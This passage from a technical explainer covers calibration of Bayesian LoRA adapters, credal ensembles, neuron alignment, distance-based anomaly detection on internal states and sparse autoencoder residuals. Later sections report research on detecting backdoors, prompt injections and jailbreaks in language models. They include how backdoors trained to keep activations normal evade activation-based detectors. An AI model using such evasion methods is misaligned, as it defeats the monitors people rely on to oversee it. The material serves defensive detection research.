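| TFB | 22.4 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 22.0 |

Dropout had almost no effect, probably because it disturbs only the adapter's small contribution. BLoB did well throughout, but temperature scaling matched or beat it on ARC-Challenge with the larger models, using a single run per answer. The Winogrande column understates how well BLoB compares with temperature scaling, because temperature scaling could use 30,164 held-out examples there, far more than the 640 used for training.

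A model can also have a low ECE without having learned the task. On the same Winogrande task, the 0.6-billion-weight model with BLoB had an ECE of 1.6 points but got 50.1% of the answers right, about the same as guessing. The plain adapter got 57.4% right but had an ECE of 40.1 points.

The results for Laplace-LoRA are contradictory. The 8-billion-weight model answered 88% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 12 of the 42.9 points, and the rest must be underconfidence. But when Lin and colleagues used Laplace-LoRA on Llama-2-7B, the ECE on the same benchmark fell from 26.1 to 7.5 points. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) used it on Gemma-2-9B. The ECE was 0.9 points on one set of science questions but 43.5 on trivia questions with a supporting passage. An ensemble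 of five adapters had an ECE of 4.5 on the same trivia questions. Differences in models and settings may explain part of the contradiction, but an engineer can't assume that the method will work on a new task.

The largest model in these comparisons was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion per token. On maths problems, Lin and colleagues used their own method to reduce its ECE from 9.0 to 6.3 points, while accuracy stayed at about 62%. Temperature scaling had almost no effect in this test. The method's developers ran the test themselves, and the model is small next to the trillion-weight models of 2026.

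Bayesian adapters helped most when training data were scarce. With Qwen3-4B on Winogrande, BLoB lowered the ECE from 29.4 to 13.4 points after training on 160 examples, but only from 7.6 to 4.6 after training on 10,234. Samplawski and colleagues also added heavy noise to medical images. The model with a plain adapter remained confident in its wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA made the model much less certain, as did temperature scaling.

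Disagreement can also guide the choice of training examples. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly added the ten on which the sampled networks disagreed most. The non-Bayesian methods chose examples by total entropy instead. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA then gave the right answers higher probabilities than the non-Bayesian methods did. Because both the model and the selection rule changed, the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from measuring disagreement.

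### Keeping the range instead of the average

A credal model keeps the lowest and highest probability that any network in the ensemble gives to each answer. Manchingal and colleagues let the system give a single answer only if its lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise, the system returns all the answers that this comparison hasn't ruled out. In the first row of the entropy table, every network gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, so the system returns A. In the second row, A ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 and B from 0.1 to 0.7, so it returns both. The rule responds only to disagreement between networks, so if three networks all gave A 51%, the system would still return only A.

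The researchers trained five deliberately different adapters for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The system with Gemma-2-9B gave a single answer to 47.6% of questions about a passage, but only 3.6% when the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one. Disagreement among the adapters explains only part of the drop, because for longer answers the method also raises every upper limit by the probability of answers it never wrote out, and that probability was higher with the wrong passage.

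The same tests compared total entropy with disagreement, using the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The entropy of the averaged adapters scored 0.806 at finding the model's own wrong answers, and disagreement alone scored 0.723. Disagreement was better at detecting a wrong passage, scoring 0.854 against 0.830. The credal lower limit scored highest on both tasks, at 0.844 and 0.873, although disagreement was better at detecting wrong passages on Qwen2.5-7B.

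On multiple-choice questions, the ranges contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 groups of answers with similar confidence. But a range's width depends on the number of adapters, because adding one can widen the range and never narrow it. A credal range therefore has no stated error rate, unlike a 95% interval.

### Whether an adapter's posterior covers the frozen weights

The plain adapters in the cost comparison have 4.48 million weights, less than 0.1% of Llama-2-7B. The other weights stay fixed as if they were known exactly, although another pretraining run would have produced different ones. The law of total variance shows what this leaves out. For a logit margin *m*,

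$$\mathrm{Var}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{W_0}\big[\mathrm{Var}(m \mid W_0)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{W_0}\big(\mathbb{E}[m \mid W_0]\big)$$

An adapter posterior estimates the variance inside the first term for one set of frozen weights. It provides no information about the second term, the variation between pretrained models.

Samplawski and colleagues nevertheless write that such a posterior captures uncertainty "in the full weight space". This is true in the sense that *BA* has the same shape as *W*₀ and a random *A* can change every entry of the combined matrix. But the possible changes are restricted. BLoB uses the same *B* in every sample, so with rank 8 the noise can move a layer's output in only 8 of 4,096 possible directions.

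A better defence is that the adapter measures only what the fine-tuning data left uncertain for this particular base model. Manchingal and colleagues similarly describe their adapters as a sensitivity analysis of fine-tuning decisions. This measurement is useful to a company that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred examples, since it can collect more examples but can't repeat the pretraining. The shrinking benefit on larger Winogrande training sets also fits this interpretation.

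The spread over adapters can understate gaps in the base model's knowledge. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on elementary science questions and then tested it on law, where it got about 38% right. Their method reduced the ECE on law from 35.2 to 16.5 points, compared with 5.7 on the science questions, so the spread reflected only some of the model's ignorance of law. And if the model learned something false in pretraining that the fine-tuning data don't cover, all the adapters will probably repeat it with little disagreement.

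### Why neuron 17 has no counterpart

Separately pretrained networks would include the missing variation, but they don't give a margin of error for an individual neuron. The order of the nodes in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping the two internal nodes of the small network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. In general, for any permutation matrix *P*,

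$$W_2 P^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(P W_1 x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

because ReLU acts on each node separately. After the swap, the first node has a value of 0 instead of 2.3. If half of an ensemble's members had each order, the "first node" would have a mean of 1.15 and a standard deviation of 1.15, even though all the members compute exactly the same function. A block of 3,072 nodes, the size of one expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, can be ordered in more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ ways.

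Dropout, the Laplace approximation and adapters on a shared base avoid this problem because they vary the weights around one trained network. Neuron 17 is the same neuron in every sample, so an engineer can measure its spread. These methods can give a margin for a single neuron because they leave out the variation between separately trained networks. The comparisons above tested only the models' answers, so they don't show whether the spreads at internal nodes are accurate.

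Alignment is meant to undo the shuffling. Tatro (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, matched neurons by comparing their activations. In a simple version, the engineer runs the same inputs through two networks, correlates every neuron in a layer of one with every neuron in the same layer of the other, and picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, used alignment to merge two separately trained image classifiers. After they reordered one network's neurons, the loss did not rise anywhere on the straight line between the two sets of weights. Averaging the weights of separately trained networks without alignment usually loses a great deal of accuracy, according to *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025).

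However, a successful merger doesn't prove that the neurons correspond. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) cites a finding that very wide networks can be merged without any alignment, because the merged network then behaves like an ensemble of the two. Ainsworth and colleagues themselves give a counterexample to the idea that reordering always brings trained networks together, and *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that the evidence covers only networks that meet certain conditions. One network may also use several neurons to compute what another computes with one, so those neurons can't be paired one-to-one. An engineer who aligns networks to get a margin for a neuron should therefore report how well each pair correlates and leave out neurons without a good match.

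Aligning an ensemble is harder than aligning a pair of networks. One algorithm from *Git Re-Basin* aligns each network with the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* points out that this average may be a poor network. Aligning every network with a single member avoids this problem, but the margins then depend on which member is used.

Comparing whole representations avoids the matching. The engineer runs the same set of inputs through each network and makes a table of how similar the hidden states are for every pair of inputs. One way to measure the similarity is to multiply the two hidden states entry by entry and add up the products. For the hidden states (2.3, 0) and (1, 0.5), the result is 2.3. Swapping the two nodes gives (0, 2.3) and (0.5, 1), and the result is still 2.3. Rotating both hidden states in the same way doesn't change it either,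 which matters in the residual stream, where separately trained networks may use different directions for the same feature. Centred kernel alignment, a widely used score, compares the two networks' tables after removing their averages and overall scale.

These comparisons can show how much an ensemble's members differ in which inputs they treat as similar. An engineer can also compare a layer's contribution to the logit margin across the networks, or the outputs of probes trained separately on each network to detect the same property. These quantities mean the same thing in every network, so their spread is a usable margin of error for the layer or property, though not for individual neurons.

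## Defining a normal internal state and measuring distance from it

An engineer with only one trained network can record its internal states on many ordinary inputs and check whether the state for a new input looks normal. The result depends on what "normal" means and on five choices: the reference inputs, the coordinates that describe a state, the distance measure, the threshold, and the test of whether the detector finds anything useful.

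### Usual and correct

A norm can be what usually happens, such as normal rainfall in April, or what ought to happen, such as keeping promises. A state's distance from past activations measures only how usual the state is.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The state is usual | The model adds two small numbers | The model repeats a common misconception that it learned in training |
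| The state is unusual | The model solves a new kind of problem | A hidden trigger in the prompt makes the model write something harmful |

A distance-based detector can catch the hidden trigger, but it may also flag the new kind of problem. It will miss the misconception, because the model has been in a similar state many times before.

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) tested a detector for backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants during training and that a trigger in the prompt switches on. In one of their Llama-3-8B models, the planted behaviour also appeared on clean prompts, so the bad state had become a usual one, and 77% of the triggered prompts got past the detector. The same thing happened with a version of Qwen2.5-14B, and the researchers left both models out of their main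 averages.

### Reference inputs

The reference set determines what counts as usual. If it contains only English prose, a correct Python program can produce an unusual state. If it contains some of every kind of input, including attacks, hardly any state is unusual. Min and colleagues used 200 clean examples as a reference and found that general instructions did not work as a reference for emails or questions about code, so each use needed its own set.

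Even a well-chosen reference set doesn't draw a sharp boundary between normal and abnormal prompts. In the sorites paradox, removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains leaves no heap. Similarly, an engineer could change an ordinary question from the reference set one word at a time until only nonsense remains. If changing one word could never make a normal prompt abnormal, the nonsense would be normal too.

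Whether an internal state is normal is better treated as a matter of degree, because the engineer chose the reference inputs and no further fact fixes a boundary. Reporting that a state is "farther out than 99.2% of the reference states" is therefore more informative than labeling it "abnormal". An automatic system still needs a threshold, but the right one depends on how much harm false alarms and missed cases would cause.

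The reference set can also differ from new inputs in ways unrelated to the anomaly. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) faced this problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag answers that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the answers look fine. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, city populations and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it contained Bob.

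The reference set contained only Alice prompts, so a detector could score well just by reacting to any other name. The researchers therefore used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names missing from the reference set. Detection did not improve for all but one kind of question, and it often got much worse.

The reference and test questions also differed in difficulty, with the reference questions taken from the easiest quarter and the test questions from the hardest. In one set of science questions, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so nearly every test question differed from the reference set, whichever name it contained. On these questions, the detectors did little better than guessing on Mistral, with an average AUROC of 0.52, and worse than guessing on Llama, at 0.42.

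### Coordinates and outlier dimensions

An engineer can describe a state by its individual nodes or by directions that combine many nodes. Because of superposition, the directions are often more meaningful. An engineer can also use the difference between one layer's hidden state and the next, which isolates what a single layer adds. Min and colleagues compared 16 signals on Llama-3 and found that this difference best separated triggered prompts from clean ones.

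Some coordinates of a transformer's hidden state, called outlier dimensions, can vary far more than the rest. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 30 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate holds 18% of the total variance. A routine move from one to two standard deviations above its average raises the squared distance from the average state by 2,700, whereas an ordinary coordinate that moves to ten standard deviations raises it by only about 100. Changes in plain Euclidean distance therefore mostly reflect the outlier dimension.

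The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread. If λ₁ to λₙ are the variances along the main axes of the reference states, it is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

It equals 4,096 if all 4,096 variances are the same and 1 if a single direction holds all the variance. In the example with one outlier dimension, it is about 31.

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured this ratio, divided by the number of axes, in eight language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. In all eight models, it fell to its lower bound in the middle layers and rose again in the last ones. In those middle layers, a plain distance would measure little more than position along one direction. They also compared the models' last layers and found that giving the outlier dimensions less weight did not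 change the models' ranking.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the imbalance, but it also magnifies coordinates that hardly vary. Min and colleagues consider this an advantage, because attacks cause large shifts in coordinates that stay nearly constant on clean prompts. With image classifiers, however, the magnification can hurt detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimated variances from ordinary images and gradually made them all equal. Detection of foreign images improved at every step, even though the resulting model described the ordinary images less well.

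### Four ways to measure distance

The *z-score* of a node is its distance from its average, divided by its standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The first node of the small network, which was three standard deviations above its average, therefore has a z-score of 3.

*Mahalanobis distance* combines many nodes and takes their correlations into account. If **μ** is the average state and Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference states, the distance of a state *h* is

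$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Suppose two nodes each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. They are usually high or low together, as in the state (2, 2), but in the state (2, −2) one is high and the other is low. The z-scores have the same size in both states, but the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second. For a classifier, engineers often calculate the distance to the average state of every class and keep the smallest.

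*Nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from a new state to the closest reference state, or to the *k*-th closest. It works even if the reference states form an irregular shape, because it doesn't require them to cluster around a single average. The related local outlier factor compares the density of reference states around the new state with the density around its neighbours.

A *learned density* is a second model's estimate of how probable each state is, and states with low density count as unusual. However, density depends on the coordinates used to describe the state. If a number *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is the same everywhere in that range. But the density of *x*² is highest near 0 and lowest near 1, so a density threshold would flag values near 1 even though the underlying data are the same.

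### Distance in thousands of dimensions

Most points of a Gaussian cloud lie near the centre in two or three dimensions, but hardly any do in 4,096 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1. A point's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 4,096 squares that each average 1, so the distance is about √4,096, or 64. The standard deviation of that distance is about 0.7, so nearly all points lie between 62 and 66 from the centre.

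A state exactly at the average has a distance of zero and the highest possible density, but ordinary states lie about 90 standard deviations away from it. A detector that flags only large distances would therefore miss a software fault that replaced every activation with its average. Li and colleagues note that a region of high density can contain very little of the total probability. A detector should then check whether a state is typical, but "typical" has several definitions, and the choice between them can be arbitrary.

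A distance over many nodes can also hide a large error at one of them. If one of the 4,096 nodes is ten standard deviations from its average, the total distance rises from 64 to about 64.8, which is ordinary variation. If instead every node shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, the total distance rises to about 66.8, which is four standard deviations above normal, although no single node looks unusual. Catching both problems requires a test for single nodes as well as one for the whole state.

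Nearest-neighbour distances lose contrast for a similar reason. Two random points in this space are about 90.5 apart, and the nearest of 10,000 reference points is typically about 87 away. Contrast is usually better for real hidden states because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. But high-dimensional data tend to have hubs, a few reference points that are the nearest neighbours of many others, and these can make an abnormal state seem close to the reference set.

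Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, which has 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096 nodes. This inverse doesn't exist if the matrix is estimated from fewer than 4,097 reference states, because the states then don't vary at all in some directions. Any deviation in one of those directions would count as infinitely far.

Variance estimates can still be far off when there are more states than nodes. If 4,096 independent nodes each have a true variance of 1, the variance is 1 in every direction, but estimates from 8,192 states range from about 0.09 to 2.9. In the direction with the lowest estimate, squared deviations count about 12 times too much.

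Shrinkage reduces this error by mixing the estimated matrix *S* with a much simpler one:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\,\bar v\,I$$

Here *v̄* is the average variance and *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With α = 0.2, the range of variances in the example narrows to 0.27 to 2.5. A variance of zero becomes 0.2, so the inverse exists even for a small sample. However, real correlations also shrink, and at α = 1 they disappear. The Ledoit–Wolf method estimates the best α from the data.

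Min and colleagues have only 200 examples for hidden states with thousands of coordinates, so they calculate the distance in two steps. First, they ignore correlations between coordinates within each layer and combine the coordinates' z-scores into a single number per layer, which gives 28 to 48 numbers per prompt. They then use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to calculate a Mahalanobis distance over the layers.

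### Thresholds for a million nodes

A common rule flags a single measurement as abnormal if it lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian node exceeds this limit on 0.27% of ordinary inputs, so in a network with a million Gaussian nodes, an average of about 2,700 nodes exceed it on each ordinary input. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. If the nodes are independent, the number flagged has a standard deviation of 52. Correlations between nodes don't change the average, but they make the number vary more from one input to the next.

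The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. For a 5% risk of any false alarm among a million nodes, the limit rises to 5.45 standard deviations per node. This calculation assumes that the nodes are Gaussian even in the extreme tails, but real nodes may have heavier tails. If the nodes follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, about 14,400 of a million values lie beyond three standard deviations. About 450 lie beyond 5.45, so practically every ordinary input would set off an alarm.

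Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, avoid both problems by counting. They record each node's usual range on clean data, for instance from the 1st to the 99th percentile. The anomaly score is the number of nodes outside their range:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[a_i(x) \notin [q_{0.01},\, q_{0.99}]_i\big]$$

One test monitored 17,664 nodes of an image model. An average clean input should put about 353 of them out of range, and a detector raises an alarm only if the count is much higher. This method uses percentiles, so it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But it can miss unusual combinations, such as the state (2, −2) above, in which each node is within its usual range.

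For a combined score, an engineer can set the threshold at a percentile of the scores on reference inputs. Conformal methods do this with a guaranteed error rate, as long as new inputs come from the same distribution. Min and colleagues used the 90th percentile, which should give false alarms on 10% of clean prompts. The actual false alarm rates averaged 12.5 to 15.7% in the backdoor tests and 13 to 22% in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

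The researchers attribute the high rates to the small sample of 200, but chance alone should push some rates below 10%, and all the reported ranges lie above it. Reusing the same 200 examples to calculate the average and standard deviation of every coordinate may also have raised the rates. New inputs lie slightly farther from those averages than the examples do, by about 2% in squared distance. With 4,096 independent coordinates, that difference alone would be almost one standard deviation of the squared distance.

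False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 15% means about 1,500 false alarms for every attack.

### Whether distance answers the question

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Li and colleagues argue that a better distance or threshold cannot solve its main problem. Distance in a classifier's last layer measures whether an input produces unfamiliar internal states, and an image from a different distribution can still produce familiar ones.

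For example, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. Its training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, so its internal states for the two overlapped. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To find out how much better a detector could do, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the internal states produced by both ordinary and foreign images, although a real detector has no foreign images to learn from. On the hardest dataset, even this classifier had an AUROC below 0.95 when it used the internal states of a large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data.

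Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant directions in the internal states. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the foreign images, and the best directions for one kind of image made detection worse for others.

A classifier's uncertainty about the label is a poor measure of an image's distance from the training distribution. A photograph that shows several objects can make the classifier unsure even though it comes from that distribution. Uncertainty scores separated such photographs from foreign images, which come from outside the distribution, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier was as confident on striped textures, which were foreign, as on ordinary photographs. Bayesian estimates of weight uncertainty are also a poor measure of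 distance, because they shrink with more training data even when an image remains foreign. In a test with a Laplace approximation, detection of foreign images got worse as the training set grew.

A density learned from ordinary inputs supplies only part of the best score for detecting foreign ones, which is the ratio of *p*(*x* | foreign) to *p*(*x* | ordinary). In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary values follow a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and foreign values follow one with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary values flags points far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging only high values does better, at 0.921, but an engineer would have to know in advance that foreign values tend to be higher. If their mean were −2 instead, the same rule would score 0.079, while the density would still score 0.855.

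The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a useful detector only needs a score that correlates with the right answer for the anomalies that matter, not an exact answer to the original question. Networks also retain more information than their training task requires. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) gives evidence of this, although it doesn't discuss Li and colleagues' argument.

They split the last hidden state *h* into a part along the weight vector *w* of the predicted class and a remainder:

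$$h = h_\parallel + h_\perp, \qquad h_\parallel = \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

The remainder does not affect the predicted class's logit, but it tends to point in a similar direction for ordinary images of the same class and elsewhere for foreign images. CORE measures the angle between an image's remainder and the usual direction for the predicted class, standardises this score, and adds it to a standardised confidence score based on the logits.

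The researchers compared CORE with 16 other detectors. The table gives some of the detectors' average AUROC over eight sets of foreign images. The first two classifiers were trained on small images in 100 classes, and the others on ImageNet.

| Detector | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 0.802 | 0.772 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
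| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| Mahalanobis, with every state scaled to length 1 | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 |

Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.815 on ResNet-18 but did worse than guessing on ViT, a vision transformer. This was partly because of the model and partly because the ImageNet tests used only 1% of the training images as a reference. The ViT score rose to 0.778 with all the training images but was only 0.370 with 10%, so a larger reference set doesn't always help. CORE's scores for the ImageNet models changed by less than 0.01 between the smallest and largest reference sets, probably because an average direction takes fewer examples to estimate than a covariance matrix.

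CORE's advantage therefore held up better than most when the model changed, as did the benefit of scaling every state to the same length. But CORE still isn't reliable enough to use, because at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, it accepted 59% of the foreign ones on average. Li and colleagues are right that no detector of this kind works for every anomaly, but the results don't rule out detectors aimed at particular kinds.

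RangeAD's results also depended on the kind of anomaly. Hinkamp and colleagues tested it on an ImageNet model with two sets of unfamiliar images. On optical illusions involving animals, RangeAD had an AUROC of 0.989, and isolation forest, a standard method that doesn't use the model's internal states, had 0.999. On astronomical images, RangeAD scored 0.963 and isolation forest 0.498. On 12 sets of tabular data, the weakest version of RangeAD averaged 0.79, slightly above the best competitor's 0.76. RangeAD was also the fastest method tested, because it uses activations the network computes anyway. The tests included sound recordings but no language models.

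### Detecting unusual processes in language models

Johnston and colleagues' results on quirky models show how much a detector's success depends on the model and task. The table gives the average AUROC of all the detectors they tried.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

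Scores on arithmetic were high for both Mistral and Llama. The score on city populations dropped for Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer those questions differently for the two kinds of names. Sentiment was hard to detect in both models. Averaged over all tasks, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama.

Changing the distance measure made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of a count of sparse-autoencoder features that never occurred in the reference set. Detectors based on how much each part of the network affects the answer were less closely related, with a correlation of 0.60. They did worse overall but sometimes worked where the others failed. Simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve detection.

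On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance worked about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.828) as when it gave a wrong one (0.790). Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch cases like the first, where the output looks normal. The result also confirms that distance doesn't measure correctness. The detector may still have reacted to the names, because the models had learned to tell the two groups of names apart.

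Access to unlabelled test data helped. A detector that looked for directions in which the test data varied more than the reference set reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This detector needs a batch that already contains anomalies, so it can't detect the first one.

An attacker can also train a model to keep its activations looking normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore compare how inputs depend on the weights, not what activations they produce. Their method makes many small random changes to the trained weights. After each change, it records the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input, using the model's original answer as the label. The score is the average correlation between the new input's loss and the losses of the *n* trusted examples:

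$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}_\theta\big(\ell(x_i;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta)\big)$$

If two inputs rely on the same weights, their losses tend to rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that the model processes the new input differently. The researchers argue that a well-hidden backdoor has to use directions in weight space that hardly affect ordinary answers, because otherwise it would damage normal performance and someone would notice.

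They planted backdoors that made language models reply with an insult. The table compares the AUROC of their method with that of Mahalanobis distance and that of the best of four activation-based detectors, one of which is Mahalanobis distance.

| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
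| A fixed tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography that implies the user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to keep activations looking normal | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The advantage over activations is largest for the two harder backdoors, but the researchers report those results only for the 2-billion-weight model. When they switch models, they report results only for the fixed tag, which every method in the table detected well. The figures also leave out prompts on which the backdoor didn't work as intended.

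The method scored 0.93 on a benchmark of backdoored image classifiers, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. The score combines blocked attacks with lost accuracy. Keenan and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best score on the test data, which a user without labelled attacks couldn't do.

Functional attribution takes many runs and gradient calculations, while activation-based methods typically need one run per input. The researchers suggest running a fast detector first and using functional attribution to check what it flags. The model's internal processing of the trusted examples must also be trustworthy, not just its answers. Performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger.

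Min and colleagues built a detector that checks the last token of the prompt before the model writes anything. They tested it on 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor, and it slowed the models by less than 0.1%.

| Model | Backdoor attacks that got past | False alarms on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% (4.2% without one excluded model) | 12.5% |
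| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% (1.3% without one excluded model) | 15.7% |

These results held up fairly well across models, but the best single layer varied widely. In Gemma-2, late layers usually separated triggered prompts best, with an average AUROC of 0.955 in the last third of the network. In Llama-3, the best layer was most often in the middle. A layer chosen on Gemma-2 could easily be the wrong one for Llama-3, and combining all layers avoids having to choose.

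The same method also detected prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model is supposed to process. The researchers set up separate references for emails and for questions about code, and the method detected every injection written as ordinary text in both. When the injections were written as code, it still detected all of them in emails. In questions about code, where a wider range of code looks normal, it detected only 43% on Llama-3 but 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

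Its jailbreak results are harder to interpret. The detector flagged 92 to 100% of one well-known type of jailbreak across the four models, but it also flagged harmful requests with no jailbreak, at rates from 27% on Llama-3 to 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. Since the reference set consisted of ordinary instructions, part of the jailbreak signal may come from the unusual subject rather than the attack.

The detector is also vulnerable to an attacker who knows how it works. Min and colleagues trained three backdoors on Llama-3 to keep the detector's distance score low. When this training pressure was strongest, 76.5% of attacks using one backdoor evaded detection, up from none before. For the other two backdoors, the figures were 4% and 16.5%. The largest language model in any of these detection tests has 14 billion weights, less than 1% as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

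## Measuring what an interpretation tool misses

An unusual internal state may deserve a closer look, but engineers can't learn what it represents from its distance from normal. For that, researchers use interpretation tools, which describe a state as a list of readable features or as an English sentence. All these descriptions are incomplete, and some are wrong. Researchers can measure how much a description leaves out and how much it changes when they repeat the analysis.

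### Sparse autoencoders and their residuals

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that works around superposition by rewriting a hidden state as a sum of a few feature directions. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write its calculation as

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

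The encoder, *W*_enc, first computes a score for every feature in the SAE's dictionary, which usually has many more features than the hidden state *x* has nodes. The function σ then sets most scores to zero. In a TopK SAE, for example, it keeps only the *k* largest. The decoder, *W*_dec, multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give the reconstruction, *x̂*. Training makes *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while keeping few features active. Researchers label the features afterwards, usually by reading texts that activate them.

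The residual is whatever the reconstruction misses:

$$r = x - \hat{x}$$

Suppose an SAE has no biases and uses the three directions from the first section, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Projecting a hidden state of (2, 0.5) onto these directions gives scores of 2, −0.57 and −1.43. If the SAE keeps only the largest score, the reconstruction is (2, 0) and the residual is (0, 0.5).

### Two ways to score the residual

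The more common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the average squared length of the residual divided by the total variance of the hidden states:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here *x̄* is the average hidden state. The example state has a squared length of 4.25 and its residual has a squared length of 0.25, so if *x̄* is zero, the SAE leaves 0.25/4.25, or about 5.9%, unexplained.

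That 5.9% can still change the network's answer. Suppose the later layers compute the logit margin of A over B by multiplying the first coordinate by −0.1 and the second by 1, then adding the results. The original state gives a margin of 0.3, so the network answers A. The reconstruction gives −0.2, so it answers B. FVU measures only the size of the residual, not how strongly the residual affects the output.

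Loss recovered measures the effect on the output. The researcher puts the reconstruction into the running model in place of the hidden state and compares the prediction loss with that of the original model and that of a model whose hidden state has been wiped out, for instance by setting it to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{wiped}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{wiped}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

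This percentage can also make an SAE look better than it is, because the wiped model is so bad that almost any reconstruction scores well against it. If the loss is 11.0 for the wiped model, 3.2 with the SAE and 3.0 for the original, the SAE recovers 97.5% of the loss. But the rise from 3.0 to 3.2 increases perplexity by 22%. The rise in loss is therefore more informative than the percentage.

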